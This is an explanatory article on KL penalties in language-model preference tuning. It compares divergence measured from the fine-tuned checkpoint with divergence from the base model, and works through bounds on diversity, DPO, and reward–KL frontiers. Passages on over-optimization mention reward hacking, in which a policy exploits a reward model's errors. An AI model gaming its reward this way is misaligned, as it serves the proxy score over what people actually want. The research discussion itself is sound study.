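# Measuring KL divergence from the fine-tuned checkpoint or from the pretrained base model in preference tuning

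## The reference model in preference tuning and the divergence measured from it

Preference tuning trains a language model toward responses that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. Developers nearly always limit how far the model changes in the process. Most methods subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a frozen copy of an earlier version of itself, called the *reference model*, which has usually already been through a first round of fine-tuning. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Papers often report that divergence next to the reward, and readers tend to take a low figure as a sign that the model can still give as wide a range of answers as it could before, but the figure usually leaves out any change made by the first round of fine-tuning.

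### One prompt through the pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is the *base model*, written b below. It continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model's continuation mentioned George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then a deadline in internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

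*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the example prompt "Write a story about a wise frog". A base model might continue it with a story or with the next item on a list of homework assignments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on thousands of demonstrations, which pair prompts with good answers, such as this prompt with a frog story that somebody wrote. The resulting *fine-tuned checkpoint*, s, normally answers with a story.

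Preference tuning starts from that checkpoint. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The model being tuned then generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raised the probability of those that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains the model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected story, without a separate reward model. Both methods produce the *tuned policy*, π.

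Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. A program can't check whether a frog is wise, so this prompt would be excluded unless someone added a condition that a program can check, such as "exactly three paragraphs".

### Entropy, divergence and the two directions

For a given prompt x, a model assigns a probability to every possible response y. The *entropy* of that distribution is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own responses. Its exponential is the *effective number of responses*: how many equally likely responses would give the same spread. The divergence in the usual penalty is

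KL(π || ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log ref(y|x).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. This direction, the "reverse" KL, averages over the tuned policy's outputs. Lambert explains that it is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little. Responses that the policy has stopped giving hardly affect the average. The *forward KL*, KL(ref || π), averages over the reference model's outputs, so it becomes large when the policy drops something that the reference often produces.

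A toy example with made-up numbers shows the difference. The base model chooses among eight plots for a frog story with equal probability. The fine-tuned checkpoint gives two of them 49.7% each and the other six 0.1% each. Preference tuning shifts those two to 75% and 24.4% and leaves the other six unchanged.

| | Effective number of plots | KL to the checkpoint (nats) | KL to the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
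| Base model | 8 | – | 0 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 2.1 | 0 | 1.34 |
| Tuned policy | 1.8 | 0.14 | 1.48 |

The policy appears to have barely moved if you look only at the middle column. The forward KL from the base model to the checkpoint is 3.28 nats. If the six neglected plots were ten times rarer still, it would rise to 5.00 nats, while the checkpoint's KL to the base would rise only from 1.34 to 1.38.

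### The objective, and DPO's version of it

The standard objective asks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || ref),

where r is the reward, the expectation E runs over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. The penalty is spread over the tokens as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each one.

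This problem has an exact solution, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, already wrote down:

π(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal tuned policy is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward. Whatever shape the reference had goes into the answer as a factor.

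DPO comes from reading the same equation backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r = β log[π(y|x)/ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The usual model of preferences (Bradley–Terry) sets the chance that a person prefers one response over another to σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. Both responses share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel. DPO then maximizes, over pairs of a chosen and a rejected response,

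log σ( β log [π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/ref(rejected)] ).

The DPO loss has no explicit KL term, but the reference model appears in both ratios, and β has the same role as before. Basic DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so anyone who wants the policy's KL has to measure it separately.

### Why there is a penalty at all

Ziegler and colleagues included the KL term because it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. On their style tasks, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, the term also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

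In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarization policies with different values of β and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The comparisons showed reward over-optimization. A little optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but with more, labelers' preference for them fell even though the preference predicted by the reward model did not. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

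The claim about diversity comes from the same papers. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL term deters the policy "from collapsing to a single mode", and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that maximizing reward without it turns the model into a degenerate distribution. Both points concern collapse relative to the reference model, not how much spread that model had to begin with.

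The KL penalty may also help less than is often assumed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) scored policies with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences. Varying the penalty changed how soon the gold score leveled off, but not the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. The effect was similar to stopping training early, though the paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

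That finding concerns the *reward–KL frontier*, the highest reward reachable at each level of divergence from a stated reference model. Ziegler and colleagues drew an early plot of this frontier for a 124-million-parameter model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, reports that algorithms are commonly compared at a fixed KL from the initial model, with the aim of getting the most reward for the least divergence. Measuring KL from a different reference model may shift every policy on such a plot, possibly by different amounts.

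### How the checkpoint became the reference

The convention developed in three OpenAI papers between 2019 and 2022. It is still used, although the models in those papers are now obsolete.

The first study, by Ziegler and colleagues, used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Its introduction describes the constraint as one toward "the pretrained model", which is right for the summarization tasks. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and measured divergence from the resulting model. In all the experiments, they also lowered the sampling temperature, which moves probability toward the likeliest tokens, and built this change into the reference, so even the summarization runs used a narrower distribution than the raw base model's. In one further variant, reinforcement learning began from a model that had already had supervised training on summaries.

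Stiennon and colleagues made it standard to measure divergence from the fine-tuned model. Their policy started from a model fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and the KL penalty measured the policy's divergence from that same model. InstructGPT extended this approach from summarization to general instructions.

The reasons for measuring from the fine-tuned checkpoint look mostly practical. Reinforcement learning starts at that checkpoint, so the divergence starts at zero. The reward model is most reliable near the text it was trained on, and most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from its supervised policies. Ziegler's references fit this reasoning, since they were the models whose samples the labelers had first judged. A base model spreads probability over many continuations that are not answers, so a strong pull toward it would work against what the model had just learned in SFT.

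These are good reasons for a training penalty, but they don't justify treating the checkpoint as a standard of diversity, and InstructGPT's training gives some reason to doubt that it is one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the SFT models began to overfit, by validation loss, after one pass over the demonstrations. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because that improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. It then chose the final checkpoint by reward-model score, without considering the diversity of outputs.

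InstructGPT's main variant kept one direct link to pretraining, a term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to documents from the pretraining data. OpenAI added it to recover performance lost on public benchmarks. Maximizing the probability of a body of text amounts to minimizing the forward KL from the text's distribution to the policy, so the term pulls the policy toward the pretraining distribution, but on documents and not on answers to users' prompts. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adopted the term but, without access to the pretraining data, computed it on the SFT dataset instead, which removed the direct link to pretraining.

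### What recent pipelines do

According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include the KL penalty as of 2026, with the instruction-tuned model as the most common reference and an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint as an alternative. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also describes the reference model as usually "a checkpoint right after SFT".

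Practitioners differ on whether to keep the KL penalty when a rule or program supplies the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that recent work, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, has abandoned the penalty for such tasks. They explain that it slows training and may not improve the result. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo series dropped the penalty within a year, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) still lists a KL coefficient of 0.1 for its reinforcement learning stage. Ackermann and colleagues add that when the reward comes from a learned model or a language model acting as judge, dropping the penalty encourages reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward's mistakes.

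A pipeline that drops the KL penalty in its last stage can still use a reference model in an earlier one. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, and DPO's loss requires a reference model. A policy trained without a penalty still has some divergence from each of the models it was trained from, even if no one reports it.

### The reference moves from stage to stage

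When training has several stages, the reference model can change from one stage to the next. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presents an open recipe that trains Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards using PPO. The last stage starts from the DPO model and measures KL from that model. In the 70-billion-parameter run, this KL stayed "well below 1" throughout, which the paper attributes to a low learning rate. The small KL shows that the final stage changed the model little, but it doesn't measure the changes made by SFT and DPO.

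One of their side experiments shows how much the measured KL depends on the starting checkpoint. On grade-school math problems, they ran the same reinforcement learning from a DPO checkpoint and from the weaker SFT checkpoint behind it. Both runs could reach the same level of verified reward, but at the same β the run from the SFT checkpoint incurred the larger KL because that model had to change more. Ranking the runs by reward per nat would favor the DPO run, although its KL leaves out the change that had already happened during DPO. Adding up the KL from each stage does not fix this, because KL is not a true distance and the stages need not sum to the KL between the first and last models.

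Some methods change the reference model within a single training stage. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, originally measured KL divergence from a reference such as the SFT checkpoint, while iterative variants can use the current policy as the reference. Ackermann and colleagues study "reference resets", which replace the frozen reference with a more recent copy of the policy during training. A reset returns the reported divergence to zero without changing the policy.

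Pipelines can be more complicated. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that went through distillation (training on another model's outputs), DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning (RL), then more SFT and a third round of RL. For such a model, "KL to the fine-tuned checkpoint" is ambiguous because it could refer to several checkpoints.

### Measuring diversity itself

Divergence is at best indirect evidence about diversity, so researchers also score it directly, usually by sampling many responses to the same prompt.

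- *N-gram diversity* is the share of short word sequences in the samples that are distinct, and it picks up repeated wording.
- *Sentence-embedding diversity* turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between the vectors.
- The *Vendi score* computes an effective number of different responses from a table of pairwise similarities; it runs from 1, when all samples are identical, up to the number of samples.
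- *Pass@k*, for tasks with checkable answers, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can reveal whether a model still reaches solutions that it seldom produces first.

Any of these can give *retained diversity*, which is the tuned policy's score divided by the base model's score on the same prompts. The base model's score belongs in the denominator because SFT has often removed much of the diversity before preference tuning begins.

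Papers usually report KL(π || s), the divergence of the tuned policy π from the fine-tuned checkpoint s, or the divergence from a later checkpoint. This leaves open how much a small value tells us about whether π retains the diversity of the base model b, and whether methods that look efficient on a reward–KL frontier would still look efficient if KL were measured as KL(π || b).

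## What a small divergence from the fine-tuned checkpoint proves about diversity

A small KL(π || s) shows that preference tuning moved the policy π only a little from the fine-tuned checkpoint s. The divergence of π from the base model b also depends on how SFT changed b, and an identity separates the two changes.

### The term that reports leave out

For any single response y, adding and subtracting log s(y|x) gives

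log π(y|x) − log b(y|x) = [log π(y|x) − log s(y|x)] + [log s(y|x) − log b(y|x)].

Averaging both sides over π's own responses turns this into

KL(π || b) = KL(π || s) + E_π[log s(y|x) − log b(y|x)].

The identity holds for any three models that give every response some probability. Papers usually report only KL(π || s). The expectation added to it, called the SFT term here, is the average amount by which SFT raised the log-probability of π's responses. KL(π || s) doesn't determine this term because it doesn't involve the base model.

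The SFT term is not itself a KL divergence, and it can be negative. If preference tuning changes nothing, so that π = s, it equals KL(s || b), the whole shift that SFT made. In general,

SFT term = KL(s || b) + Σ_y [π(y|x) − s(y|x)] · log[s(y|x)/b(y|x)].

The sum is positive when preference tuning moves probability further toward responses that SFT had promoted, and negative when it moves probability back. It equals the error in estimating the total KL from the base model by adding the KL of the two stages.

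### Two policies at the same distance

Suppose again that a frog story can have one of eight plots and that the base model picks each with equal probability. This time the checkpoint gives a favorite plot a probability of 0.65 and each of the others 0.05. Preference tuning might produce policy A, which raises the favorite to 0.80, or policy B, which lowers it to 0.50. Both divide the remaining probability equally among the other seven plots. All divergences are in nats.

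| | Favorite plot | Each other plot | Effective number of plots | KL to the checkpoint | SFT term | KL to the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.125 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 0.65 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.029 | 2.4 | 0.054 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.071 | 5.3 | 0.047 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

KL to the checkpoint measures roughly how far a policy moved but not in which direction. It is nearly the same for A and B, even though A has lost more than a third of the checkpoint's effective number of plots and B has gained 40%. A retains 30% of the base model's diversity, and B retains 66%. Each policy moved 0.15 of probability, A toward the favorite and B away from it, so the sum in the formula for the SFT term is +0.385 for A and −0.385 for B.

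Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the penalty differently, into a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

KL(π || s) = E_π[−log s(y|x)] − H(π).

The cross-entropy is low when π mostly gives responses that are likely under the checkpoint, and H(π) is π's own entropy. Policy A has a cross-entropy of 0.94 and an entropy of 0.89, while policy B has 1.71 and 1.67. B's responses are less likely under the checkpoint but more varied, and these differences nearly cancel in the KL, which is 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B. A single KL value therefore does not determine the entropy, which is why Slocum and colleagues propose giving each part its own coefficient in training.

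### How much of what SFT removed can come back

Policy B regained some of the base model's spread with a KL divergence of less than 0.05 nats from the checkpoint. It could do so because the checkpoint still gave every plot a probability of at least 5%. If SFT has made some responses very rare, a small KL from the checkpoint limits how much of their probability they can regain, and the limit is easy to derive.

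Let L be a set of responses that SFT made rare, for example every story in which the frog turns out not to be wise. Write q for s(L), the probability that the checkpoint gives one of them, and p for π(L). Now forget everything about a response except whether it belongs to L. By a general result, the data-processing inequality, discarding detail in this way can never increase a KL divergence, so

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−q)] ≤ KL(π || s).

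The left side can be written as the sum of p ln(1/q), (1−p) ln[1/(1−q)] and [p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)]. Of these, (1−p) ln[1/(1−q)] is never negative. The bracket is minus the entropy of a biased coin, so it is never below −ln 2. Dropping the one and replacing the other with its minimum leaves

π(L) ≤ [KL(π || s) + ln 2] / ln[1/s(L)].

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves this bound and shows that it also holds when the two probabilities and the KL are averaged over many cases. The bound therefore applies to a KL averaged over prompts, which is what papers report.

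If s(L) = 0.001 and KL(π || s) = 0.1 nats, the formula gives π(L) ≤ 0.115. This bound is looser than necessary because the formula replaces the coin's entropy with ln 2, which is a loose upper bound when p is small. The two-outcome inequality has no closed-form solution for p, but the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that one can invert it numerically to get a tighter bound. Here, that gives π(L) ≤ 0.037.

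Suppose the base model gave L a probability of 0.2 and SFT cut it to 0.001. A tuned policy within 0.1 nats of the checkpoint must still give L a probability below 0.04, a fifth of the original. Restoring it fully would take at least 0.88 nats. So when the checkpoint is narrow, a very low KL to it is evidence against diversity relative to the base model, because it guarantees that most of what SFT removed is still missing. The KL penalty also discourages recovery during training, since, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) points out, the penalty for a response grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that response approaches zero.

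In practice, fine-tuned checkpoints can produce a narrow range of answers. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, fine-tuned a small model on worked solutions to math problems, and the entropy of its final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85. If those figures are in nats, the effective number of answers fell from 11.6 to 2.3. Pass@100 rose from 62% to 66%, so many of the lost answers must have been wrong. The starting models in their main results were already instruction-tuned, so comparisons with those models would not include diversity lost in the earlier tuning.

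### How much more can disappear

The same two-outcome inequality also covers responses that the checkpoint gives but the tuned policy drops. Setting p = 0 leaves ln[1/(1−q)] on the left side. A policy that deletes a set of responses and rescales the rest has exactly this KL to the checkpoint. Deleting 5% of the checkpoint's probability gives a KL of 0.051 nats, about the same as for policy A or B.

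| KL to the checkpoint (nats) | Most that the policy can give to responses the checkpoint gave 0.1% | Largest share of the checkpoint's responses that the policy can drop entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 39% |
| 1 | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 39% | 86% |
| 6 | 91% | 99.8% |

A policy with a low KL from the fine-tuned checkpoint can still have lost diversity. The top of the table shows that at 0.1 nats, the policy can hardly bring back rare responses, but it may have stopped giving responses that made up nearly a tenth of the checkpoint's output.

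Losing a small share of the checkpoint's outputs can matter a lot when people sample many times. If the checkpoint solves a math problem in 5% of its attempts, its pass@100 on that problem is 99.4%. A policy that drops those solutions and changes nothing else has a pass@100 of zero, at a KL of 0.051 nats. Losses of this kind occur, though not necessarily at such a small KL. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one at the numbers of samples they drew.

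Disagreement among raters can also lead to collapse at a small KL divergence. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time, ignoring any difference in the reference model. If the checkpoint had been split evenly between the two, the KL divergence from it after this near-total collapse would be about 0.69 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns more generally that extremely small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

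A low KL rules out collapse into verbatim repetition. Suppose the checkpoint gives any full-length story a probability of at most e^−100, which is plausible for a few hundred tokens. By the bound on π(L), a policy within 6 nats of that checkpoint can repeat any one story word for word at most 7% of the time. The policy can still repeat one plot in different words. If the checkpoint used that plot in one story out of 400, a policy can use it every time with a KL of only 6 nats.

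### Reported values and their units

Whether 0.1 or 6 nats is more realistic depends partly on whether the divergence is reported per response or per token. KL(π || s) as defined here is the sum of the token-by-token divergences along a whole response, averaged over π's outputs. The average per token is much smaller. For example, 0.02 nats per token over 300 tokens is 6 nats for the response. A reported "KL of 0.02" would look negligible, but every bound so far would have to use the 6 nats.

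Entropy has the same problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, distinguishes between the average entropy of a token, the entropy of a response, and the entropy of the extracted answers. In some of the models that Wu and colleagues examined, the average token-level entropy rose after reinforcement learning while the entropy of the final answers fell.

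For whole responses, the clearest reference points come from best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The KL of this procedure from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* started from an SFT checkpoint and used n up to 1,000 for its initial fits and up to 60,000 for a later test, or about 6 and 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. The paper concludes that KL should not be used to compare how much two different algorithms have optimized. KL is no safer for comparing how much diversity they preserved.

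A divergence of 6 nats guarantees little diversity, as best-of-1,000 shows. More than 99.99% of the time, the selected response is one the reward model ranks in the top 1% of the checkpoint's responses. If the reward model scores one kind of story much higher than others, users will get that kind.

Developers have a reason to go that far. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a consensus that a post-trained policy should stay within a set KL budget K of a reference policy. In a simplified model where rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2K). A budget of 0.1 nats allows a gain of less than half a standard deviation, and 6 nats allows about 3.5. They also derive that the budget should grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of preference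 comparisons relevant to a prompt. Their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, so that logarithm is at most 12.6. They call the reference a "base policy" in their theory, but in their experiments it is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

The divergence is sometimes smaller. In the last stage of Tülu 3, for example, the KL from the DPO model stayed below 1. A low average can also hide large changes on a few prompts. If the KL is 2 nats on one prompt in twenty and zero on the others, the average is only 0.1 nats.

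### Limits on scores and on entropy

The bound on rare responses requires specifying a set L and knowing its probability under the checkpoint. Results that need only the KL divergence are more general but weaker.

Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance between two models is at most √(KL/2). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the models give to any set of responses. The limit can be quite tight: for policies A and B, it is 0.165 and 0.154, and the true distance is 0.15 for both. The same limit applies to the difference between the models' average scores, for any score between 0 and 1 that depends on a single response. Khan and colleagues use it to bound how much a model's performance on other tasks can change during fine-tuning, but they state it as √(2·KL), which is twice as large as necessary. At 0.1 nats, the tighter version allows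 a change of up to 22 percentage points.

From 2 nats upward, the bound from Pinsker's inequality is 1 or more, so it doesn't restrict the difference in probability. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a bound that stays below 1 at any finite KL. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states this bound as √(1 − e^−KL) and recommends it for large divergences. At 6 nats, however, the bound is 0.999, which excludes almost nothing.

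Another reason these limits work poorly for diversity scores is that each score depends on several samples from the same prompt, and the KL between two sets of k independent samples is k times the KL for one sample. For an average distance between pairs of responses, scaled from 0 to 1, Pinsker's limit on the change is √KL, or 0.32 at 0.1 nats per response. For pass@100, the same 0.1 nats per response adds up to 10 nats. Pinsker's limit then exceeds 1 and allows any change in the score, including the math problem's fall in pass@100 from 99.4% to zero.

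One might hope to bound the entropy directly. Jabbour and Datta (2023), in *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities*, restate a classical result of this kind, due to Csiszár. If T is the total variation distance and N the number of possible responses, then, in nats,

|H(π) − H(s)| ≤ T · ln(N − 1) + h(T),

where h(T) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability T. With eight plots and T = 0.15, the right side is 0.71 nats. Policy A's entropy fell by 0.44 and policy B's rose by 0.34, so the bound is at least of the right size.

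For full texts, the formula's limit on entropy change is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, the number of possible responses N is so large that ln N is about 2,300, and a KL of 0.1 nats allows an entropy change of about 515 nats. If responses can have any length, N is infinite and the formula gives no limit. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) obtains a bound for that case by adding a constraint on a mean.

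A better proof would not strengthen the bound, because Jabbour and Datta give a pair of distributions that reaches it exactly. The same construction works for text. Suppose the checkpoint gives one response 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over every possible string of 200 tokens. A policy that always gives the favored response has a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats from this checkpoint, but its entropy is about 230 nats lower. Almost all of the lost strings would be gibberish, which entropy over whole texts still counts as spread. A useful statement about diversity therefore needs categories that people care about, such as plots or final answers, for which N is small enough to make the bound informative.

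### A uniform base and a real one

In the eight-plot example, KL to the base ranks the policies exactly as their effective number of plots does. This follows from the choice of a uniform base. When b gives each of N responses the probability 1/N,

KL(π || b) = ln N − H(π),

so one more nat of divergence is one less nat of entropy. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, starts from divergence for this sort of reason and defines the entropy of discrete distributions from it.

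Real base models are not uniform, so KL to the base does not correspond exactly to a policy's entropy. Suppose the base model itself had given the favorite plot 0.65 and each of the others 0.05. Policies A and B would then have a KL to the base of 0.054 and 0.047, and KL to the base would measure their spread as poorly as KL to the checkpoint did. This is because KL(π || b) is the cross-entropy between π and b minus the entropy of π, and the cross-entropy is the same for every policy only if b is uniform.

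Continuations that are not answers also affect KL to the base. Suppose the base model responds to the frog prompt with a story only once in 100 attempts. A policy that always tells a story, but keeps the plots in the base model's proportions, has a KL to the base of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If another base model always told a story, with the eight plots equally likely, a policy that reduced those eight plots to one would have a KL to that base of only ln 8, or 2.1 nats.

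## How reward–divergence frontiers change with the reference model

Each reference model has its own reward–KL frontier, and switching the reference can reverse which of two policies with the same reward has the lower KL divergence.

### The best policy for a given reference

For a fixed prompt, the optimum quoted earlier is π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. To see that no other policy does better, solve it for the reward, as DPO does, and substitute the result into the training objective. For any policy π, this gives

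E_π[r] − β KL(π || ref) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting. The tilted policy stays close to the reference when β is large and moves toward the highest-reward responses as β shrinks.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that varying β, the weight on the KL penalty, gives the highest reward attainable at every KL budget. This limit applies to any method, including best-of-n sampling, which does not optimize the KL-penalized objective.

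The equation also gives the cost of being off the frontier. If π earns the same expected reward as π*, then

KL(π || ref) = KL(π* || ref) + KL(π || π*).

The excess divergence exactly equals the policy's KL divergence from the best policy. It doesn't show whether the policy has moved toward the base model or in a useless direction.

### What the policy inherits from its reference

Z cancels when one compares two responses under the best policy:

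log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the two responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, whatever β is. In the earlier example of eight frog plots, suppose the base model gives each plot a probability of 0.125, while the checkpoint gives a favorite 0.65 and each of the others 0.05. The favorite is then 13 times as likely as any other plot under the checkpoint. If the reward model scores the favorite and one other plot equally, the favorite remains 13 times as likely as that plot under the best policy when KL is measured from the checkpoint.

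Weakening the penalty does not help. Suppose those two plots earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. With the fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference, as β approaches zero, the policy stops producing the other six and splits its probability 93% to 7% between the two good plots, which gives an effective number of 1.3. With the base model as the reference, the split would be even and the effective number would be 2.

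GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the ratio to work out the policy that perfect optimization would produce. They find that this policy often concentrates on one kind of response, so better optimization would only bring the trained policy closer to collapse. One cause is a reference model that gives some responses much more probability than others with the same reward. This case is common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually earns 1. Penalizing the forward KL changes the formula for the optimum, but equally rewarded responses still have the same probability ratio as under the reference.

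The other cause is a weak penalty combined with small differences in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other. Human preferences can produce the same effect at a larger β, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of an 80% majority. A broad reference model does not prevent this.

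When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, two responses are equally likely at one value of β, which equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in the reference's log-probabilities. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, this formula predicted that the policy would switch from the likelier response to the better one at β ≈ 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. In the frog example, when divergence is measured from the fine-tuned checkpoint, a neglected plot with a reward 0.25 higher than the favorite's becomes the more likely of the two only when β falls below about 0.097. When divergence is measured from the base model, the better plot is more likely at every β.

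The same paper tested the language model Qwen2.5-3B on a task with two correct answers, "1" and "2", each earning a reward of 1. Over a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which was already more likely under the starting model. The formula explains why training did not correct the imbalance, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. An exact optimum would have kept the original ratio, and no run should have ended on "2", so something in the training process made the loss of diversity worse.

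GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward to remove the inherited ratio. MARA picks one good response z that has high probability under the reference and gives every other good response y the reward r(z) + β[log ref(z) − log ref(y)]. With this reward, ref(y) cancels in the optimum, so all good responses become equally likely. On the two-answer task, many runs then gave "1" and "2" almost equally often.

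The results on open-ended chat were more mixed. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B, the better of two MARA variants raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 to 4.62, while GRPO lowered it to 3.96. Sentence-embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under both methods. By design, MARA can raise the reward only of responses that the policy samples during training. Even if it made every good text equally likely, plots that can be worded in more ways would still appear more often.

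### The checkpoint penalty as an added reward

KL(π || b) equals KL(π || s) plus the SFT term, so the usual objective can be rewritten with the base model as its reference:

E_π[r] − β KL(π || s) = E_π[r + β log(s/b)] − β KL(π || b).

The two sides are equal for every policy. Penalizing divergence from the checkpoint is therefore equivalent to penalizing divergence from the base model and adding a bonus, β log[s(y)/b(y)], for responses that SFT made more likely. Since SFT raises the probability of the demonstrations, the bonus roughly rewards responses that resemble them.

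*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) interprets the same ratio as a reward, noting that any fine-tuned model is the solution to a KL-penalized problem with the pretrained model as the reference and β log(s/b) as the reward. SFT can thus be treated as an earlier round of reward maximization with an implicit reward.

At β = 0.1, the bonus in the frog example is 0.16 for the favorite plot and −0.09 for each of the others. One of the others would need a preference reward 0.26 higher than the favorite's to become equally likely. Lowering β shrinks the bonus and the penalty on divergence by the same factor, so the 13 to 1 ratio stays the same.

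Some of the bonus is worth keeping. Suppose again that the base model tells a story only once in 100 attempts. Every plot's ratio s/b is then 100 times larger, so the bonus for telling any story rises by 4.6β. Non-answers get a large negative bonus. The bonus therefore rewards answering, which developers want, but it also favors some answers over others, and that preference may be an accident of the demonstrations. Measuring the penalty from the base model removes both effects, and the policy then has to learn to answer from the preference reward.

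In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) found that one combined reward was enough to train a model to write summaries within a set range of lengths. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with SFT and then PPO, and used the log-ratio between the final small model and its base to train a 7-billion-parameter base model directly. That ratio contains both the SFT bonus and the preference reward. The larger model performed comparably to one that had gone through SFT and PPO separately. They explain that summarizing required no additional knowledge. For dialogue, they gave the larger model its own SFT first and transferred only the change made to the small model after SFT.

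### Two frontiers for one reward

Tilting the checkpoint and tilting the base model give two families of policies, each optimal when KL is measured from the model that was tilted. By the excess formula, a policy from one family can lie on the other family's frontier only if it belongs to both families.

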